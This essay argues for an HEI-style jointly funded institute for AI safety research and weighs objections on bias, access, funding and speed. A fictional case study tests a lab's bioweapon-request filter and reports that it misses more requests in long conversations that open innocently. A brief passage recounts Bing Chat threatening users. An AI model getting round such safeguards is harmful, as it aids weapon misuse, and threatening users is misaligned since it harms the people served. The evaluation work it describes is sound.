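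Rules on review and publication would be much easier to add. Review is only a small part of HEI's budget, so any of these bodies could probably afford it. Without waiting for a government to join, the AI Safety Fund could appoint a second panel and require grantees to report every result.

### An invented study of a lab's safeguard

This example and its numbers are fictional. A lab called Alder sells a chatbot that can answer detailed biology questions. A second AI model, the filter, checks each conversation and stops it if the user seems to want help making a biological weapon. Alder reports that the filter blocks 98% of harmful requests. Several labs and a government agency jointly fund an institute that follows HEI's rules.

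**Agenda.** The institute consults its sponsors on its next five-year plan. The agency is considering relying on filters like Alder's and wants to know whether they work. The labs would rather learn how often filters obstruct legitimate scientists. The institute's Research Committee considers both questions worthwhile and includes them in the plan.

The committee drafts a request for applications for studies that test filters on prompts their developers have never seen. Sponsors may comment on the draft but may not apply for the money. One lab points out that the draft never defines "harmful," and the committee adds a definition. Another asks the committee to leave out long conversations and study only single questions, and the committee refuses.

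Eleven teams send preliminary applications, and the institute invites four to submit full ones. Outside experts score the full applications. One expert published with an applicant two years earlier, so she does not score that application. The committee picks a university team, and the board approves the choice after checking that the process was fair.

**Access.** The institute adapts the agreement HEI used for its reanalysis of the fine-particle studies, because HEI's investigators usually collect their own data and its ordinary rules are little help. Alder keeps ownership of the filter and its test records. The team gets complete access to both in a secure facility and must destroy its copies afterwards. Alder's engineers may answer technical questions but take no part in the analysis. Alder signs the agreement before anyone knows the results.

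In the study, auditors compare a sample of Alder's test records with the original conversations and find only trivial errors. The team then repeats Alder's test of 1,000 harmful requests. The filter misses 21 of them, or 2.1%, so Alder calculated the rate correctly.

Next the team tests whether that result holds for other requests. It recruits 40 people trained in biology, and each writes 50 new harmful requests. The filter misses 180 of these 2,000, or 9%. Most of the misses come in long conversations that begin innocently, which Alder's test did not include. The team also collects 2,000 ordinary questions from working biologists, and the filter wrongly blocks 60, or 3%.

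While this goes on, the Research Committee reads progress reports, and auditors inspect the work midway.

**Review.** The investigators write a report on every analysis they ran, including several that produced no useful results. External reviewers read the report, then the Review Committee does, but sponsors do not review it.

A statistician on the committee points out that the team's 95% confidence interval for the share of requests the filter missed, 7.7% to 10.3%, wrongly treats all 2,000 requests as independent. Requests by the same writer resemble one another, much as neighboring cities did in the particle studies, so they contain less information than 2,000 independent requests would. Allowing for this widens the interval to between 6.7% and 11.3%, but the filter still does clearly worse than Alder reported.

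The committee's commentary lists some of the study's limits. The writers were volunteers, and real attackers might be more persistent or less skilled. A request that got past the filter did not always produce a useful answer. Alder has changed the filter since the study began, so the exact figure may be out of date.

**Publication.** After a second audit, the board approves how the institute managed and reviewed the study. The institute publishes the report and commentary together, for free. It withholds the 180 requests that worked because they could help an attacker, just as HEI withholds personal health records. The access agreement already defines what counts as dangerous detail, and the Review Committee decides what fits the definition. If Alder made that decision, it could remove embarrassing findings by calling them dangerous.

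The institute does not say whether a 9% failure rate is acceptable or whether the agency should require filters. Alder can point out that its own test was accurate and that the filter stopped most of the new requests, while its critics can cite the long conversations that Alder never tested.

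## Objections to copying the model for AI, and the replies

The invented study works because Alder opens its filter to outsiders and a government agency pays its share. Real labs may not allow that access, and governments may not pay. Even if both cooperated, some critics would distrust research that the labs helped pay for.

### Whether industry money biases research despite safeguards

Companies fund more technology research than most readers could tell. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers on social media from seven leading journals. They searched public records to see whether each of the 1,210 authors had received funding from, collaborated with or worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They counted a paper as tied to industry if at least one author had such a link within the journal's required disclosure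 period of three to five years.

By that measure, 49% of the papers had ties, but only 20% disclosed any. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had them. Only 21% of authors had any ties, and the top tenth received 79% of the total years of company support. Of the papers that an academic editor handled, 35% went to an editor with recent ties to a company, and none of the published papers disclosed this.

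An industry tie does not necessarily mean bias, though. The most common kind was past collaboration with a company's employees, which need not involve money. The study found evidence of skew in topics, with industry-tied papers unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms behave. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether companies had changed researchers' priorities or had picked researchers who already shared theirs.

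*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, by the same team, describes the second possibility. A company can fund honest scientists whose methods or interests happen to suit it, then leave them alone. Choices of method also matter. Meta's researchers used a lenient statistical threshold when they reported that its platform benefited users' well-being. A later study of the 2020 election, conducted with academics, used a stricter threshold, under which a 2.6% drop in votes for Trump among people who left the platform did not count as significant. The stricter threshold is good practice when a study tests many outcomes, but it is worrying that the standard was looser for the finding Meta would have liked.

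All of this evidence concerns companies that choose whom to fund. Joint funding under HEI's rules takes that choice away, so the social media figures don't measure how an HEI-style institute would perform.

Pooling companies' money does not by itself make research independent, as the tobacco industry showed. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) describes how cigarette companies created a joint research council in 1954, with distinguished scientists as advisers. By 1986 the council had awarded more than $130 million in grants, which had led to nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers usually made the funding decisions. They rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous and sought other explanations for lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

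The tobacco council had no government sponsor, and its scientists only advised while lawyers controlled the decisions. It is unclear which of these did more damage. If it was the lawyers' control, an industry-only body such as the AI Safety Fund could protect itself by giving outside scientists the final say. But if the lack of a government sponsor did more damage, the fund shares that weakness and can't fix it by changing its rules.

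HEI's rules still leave two openings for bias. First, sponsors can influence which questions the institute asks, and the social media study found a skew in the choice of questions. Second, committee members may have ties to sponsors. Social media researchers with six or more papers in the leading journals almost always had company ties, so an AI institute that recruited the most eminent people might find that nearly all of them had ties to labs. HEI's strict ban covers only employment by a sponsor. An AI institute should probably also exclude anyone with recent lab funding, even if that means choosing less famous members.

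Abdalla and Abdalla would go further and cut most financial ties between companies and researchers. That would make researchers more independent, but they would lose data and computing power that they can't easily get elsewhere. A jointly funded team and a lab-funded team could help settle the matter by answering the same question separately, with both committed in advance to publishing.

### Access that a lab can refuse

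Carmakers could not have stopped HEI from studying pollution, but an AI lab can block much research by refusing access to its models. Outsiders can still question released chatbots and download models that developers publish, which is often enough to find a failure but not to explain it. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices that led to it.

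Researchers can quickly lose access to company data, as happened with social media. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* reports that most platforms gave researchers extensive data in the mid-2010s and that most now give little or none. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to a New York University project that was collecting data without the company's permission, and later disabled the researchers' accounts. X told some researchers to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month.

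Even willing companies have supplied bad data. Researchers in one Meta program waited almost two years for a dataset and had already produced several papers when it was found to be missing nearly half the users with identified political preferences. Nothing indicates that Meta did this on purpose. During the 2020 election research, Meta also took 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content on the platform. Reviewers did not know about these measures when they judged the work.

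HEI's reanalysis offers a partial answer. It began with an audit, and a similar audit might have caught the missing users. A secure facility can also protect confidential records without leaving their owner in control of the analysis. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* recommends a similar approach for technology companies, with an independent board deciding who gets access.

But Harvard's scientists could expect a fair reanalysis to vindicate them, and a lab that suspects its own safeguard is weak has no such incentive to grant access. An AI institute should therefore make access a condition of sponsorship and settle the terms before anyone chooses a study. These terms would bind only the labs that joined. Binding the others would take a law, possibly modeled on the European Union's Digital Services Act, which lays the groundwork for compulsory access to platform data. If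 researchers can use that act to get data that a platform would rather withhold, the case for a similar AI law will be much stronger.

### What would keep the labs paying

The Clean Air Act's 1977 testing requirement meant carmakers were going to pay for research anyway, and HEI gave them research that people might believe. No US federal law similarly requires AI labs to study the harms of their products, so a lab that disliked an AI safety institute's findings could stop funding it and save the money.

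Concern for reputation might keep the labs funding the institute, as it kept the tobacco companies funding research for decades. The companies made some use of that funding at a 1990 trial in Mississippi, where jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the council had supported. But this is a poor precedent for a research institute, because the tobacco companies were paying for research that made them look responsible, while the labs would have to keep paying for research that sometimes made them look bad.

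Oil and gas companies provide a better example. The 1977 duty covers vehicles, not drilling, yet HEI Energy's *Sponsors* lists ConocoPhillips, ExxonMobil and Halliburton among the funders of HEI's research on oil and gas production. They accept the same separation from the research as vehicle makers do. However, the program published its first research reports only in 2025, so these companies have had little time to react to findings they dislike.

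The surest remedy would be to give AI labs a choice like the one carmakers had. A law could require each lab either to test its models for specified harms, at its own expense and to a regulator's standard, or to help fund an independent institute. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues more broadly that governments should first adopt policies that produce evidence about AI risks, because waiting for strong evidence before acting can prevent anyone from collecting it. Labs might also resist a duty to fund research less than a limit on what they may build, because funding research is a lighter burden.

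Without a law, the labs could pay five years' contributions in advance. That would protect the first round of studies, but the institute would find out how committed its sponsors were only when they had to decide whether to renew after an embarrassing report.

### Who would pay the government's half

EPA was an obvious government sponsor for HEI because it regulated the carmakers and needed the science. No US agency has quite the same relationship with the AI labs. The Commerce Department's AI center does some testing, but its predecessor was small and short-lived. A general science agency could pay instead, but it would have less at stake in the results, so its involvement would reassure the labs' critics less than a regulator's would.

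Even an established regulator can be an unreliable sponsor. For 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress to cut EPA's budget by more than half. Congress gave the agency $8.82 billion, more than twice the request, and cut its science account by only 1.6%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency FY2026 Appropriations* (2026).

EPA closed its research office even though the Senate Appropriations Committee voted 26 to 2 in July 2025 for a statement that it was "appalled" by the plan. The office had about 1,500 staff, according to *Burning Down the EPA* (Sellers, Blum and colleagues, 2025), a report by a research network sharply critical of the administration. EPA began reassigning the office's scientists in September 2025, according to Harvard EELP's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026), and it notified Congress of the office's elimination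 in February 2026.

The agency's own figures, from EPA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Justification of Appropriation Estimates for the Committee on Appropriations* (2026), show how little protection the money gave:

| EPA science and technology account | 2025 actual | 2026 plan | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, in millions of dollars | 722.1 | 744.2 | 508.4 |
| Air and energy research, in millions of dollars | 94.2 | 96.0 | 32.8 |
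| Staff, in full-time equivalents | 2,042 | 1,174 | 1,483 |

Between 2025 and 2026, the account's funding grew slightly while its planned staff fell by 43%. Some of the staff may have moved to offices that EPA funds from other accounts, so the loss of scientists could be smaller than 43%. The 2027 request would cut air and energy research by about two-thirds, although Congress rejected the deepest cuts proposed the year before.

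EPA may also have less use for HEI's results. Feldscher (2026) reported in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that the agency would stop calculating the economic value of better health when it set pollution limits. HEI's sponsors renew their funding partly because they find its work useful, so a change like this could eventually matter as much to HEI as a budget cut. A multi-year agreement does not guarantee the money either. Campaigners say that EPA abruptly ended one such contract, for scientific work on the combined effects of pollution and other health threats, and they filed a records request to find out why (NYU Law, *Environmental Groups Probe EPA's Abrupt Halt to Scientific Report on Cumulative Impacts*, 2026).

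HEI has fared better than EPA's own scientists. Its new, smaller award began the same month EPA started breaking up its own research office. Support from the car industry may have helped, or the award may have been too small to attract attention.

An AI institute would be safer with several government sponsors, perhaps from different countries, so that one election could not end all of its public funding. Agreeing on a board would be harder, though, because each additional government would want a say in who sat on it.

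### Three sponsors instead of nineteen

The Health Effects Institute's 2025 annual report lists 19 vehicle and engine makers as sponsors. Suppose, for illustration, that industry pays half of an institute's budget and the sponsors split that half equally. The table compares 19 such sponsors with three AI labs.

| Illustration | 19 vehicle and engine makers | 3 AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the budget each company pays | 2.6% | 16.7% |
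| Budget lost if one company leaves and the government then cuts its half to match | 5.3% | 33.3% |

The actual contributions are unlikely to be equal, and HEI has other sources of income. HEI is also more exposed than it appears in the first column, because EPA supplied more than half of its revenue in the latest year.

If one of the three labs left, the other two could easily replace its funding. At HEI's current size, its one-sixth share would be about $2.2 million a year. But they could not replace its models and records, so the access agreement should require a departing lab to keep providing access for existing studies until they are published.

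A bad result could also give one of an AI institute's few sponsors more reason to quit than any engine maker had. A finding about diesel exhaust affects every company that makes diesel engines, whereas a finding about a chatbot's safeguard may embarrass one lab and please its competitors. But those competitors would have a reason to defend the study, and three rival labs may find it harder to agree on pressuring the institute than an industry with a common pollutant would. Nobody can say which effect would be stronger until an institute publishes a finding that hurts one of its main sponsors.

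### Five-year plans and short-lived models

HEI is slow even when its subject is urgent. In March 2025, it published a study by Kai Chen's team on air pollution and deaths during the COVID-19 lockdowns of early 2020. Another HEI study, on air pollution and COVID-19 in California, was still under review at the end of 2025. If a report on ChatGPT took as long after its release in November 2022 as Chen's study took after the lockdowns, it would come out around the end of 2027.

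Much of the delay comes before the research begins. Under its new EPA grant, HEI expects to issue one request for applications a year, each leading to four to eight studies, according to HigherGov. Preliminary applications for its satellite-data studies were due in May 2025 for work that was to start in 2026, and AI labs often replace their leading models in less time than that.

Some useful questions remain relevant after any one model is replaced, such as whether tests on short conversations predict failures in long ones, or whether a safeguard that stops amateurs also stops experts. HEI has made a similar adjustment in its energy research. Its *Energy Research Program* (2025) cites the speed of technological change as a reason to develop general frameworks for choosing between energy sources, beginning with a case study of industrial decarbonization.

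An AI institute could also do the slow work in advance by approving teams, methods and access terms once. It could then run the same tests on each new model and send only the new results to its Review Committee. It should not show results to the lab first to save time, since the lab could use the early look to prepare its defense or try to delay publication. Dangerous flaws would need an exception, with a short fixed deadline.

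This plan depends on results from old models remaining informative about new ones. A pilot could check this by running the same tests on several successive models from one lab. If the rankings of safeguards changed completely each time, even a quick version of HEI would mostly produce findings that applied only to older models, and the labs' regulators would do better to rely on testing before release.

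### HEI's structure outside vehicle research

HEI's oil and gas program is the best-documented attempt to apply the institute's structure to another industry. EPA, energy companies and the Hillman Foundation fund it, and its research and review committees are separate from those for air pollution and health. By 2025 it had ten studies under way on air emissions, noise and releases to water.

Its early results do not look like those of a captured institute. Besides the mixed findings on air pollution near wells, a team led by Jennifer Baka studied groundwater in southwestern Pennsylvania, which has a long history of drilling. The team found small increases in barium and strontium in some areas and linked them to leaks or spills. A program meant to reassure the public would have had little reason to look for such increases.

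The program shows that HEI's rules can attract a second industry and produce findings that industry might not welcome. It is weaker evidence that anyone else could build such an institute, because HEI already had staff, a reputation and a relationship with EPA, and the science was close to its existing work. Researchers can also measure much of the pollution around a well from off-site, so the program has not had to solve the access problem that AI researchers face. HEI now expects to study the combined exposures associated with data centers, but that work will not involve studying AI models.

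Institutes that other people built would be a better test. In 1990 Congress authorized a research center for urban air toxics, to be funded with both public and private money. From 2001, the British government and the mobile-phone industry jointly funded a program on phones and health, and an independent committee of scientists ran the research. The British program is the closer parallel to AI because it dealt with a new consumer technology whose makers held some of the information researchers needed.
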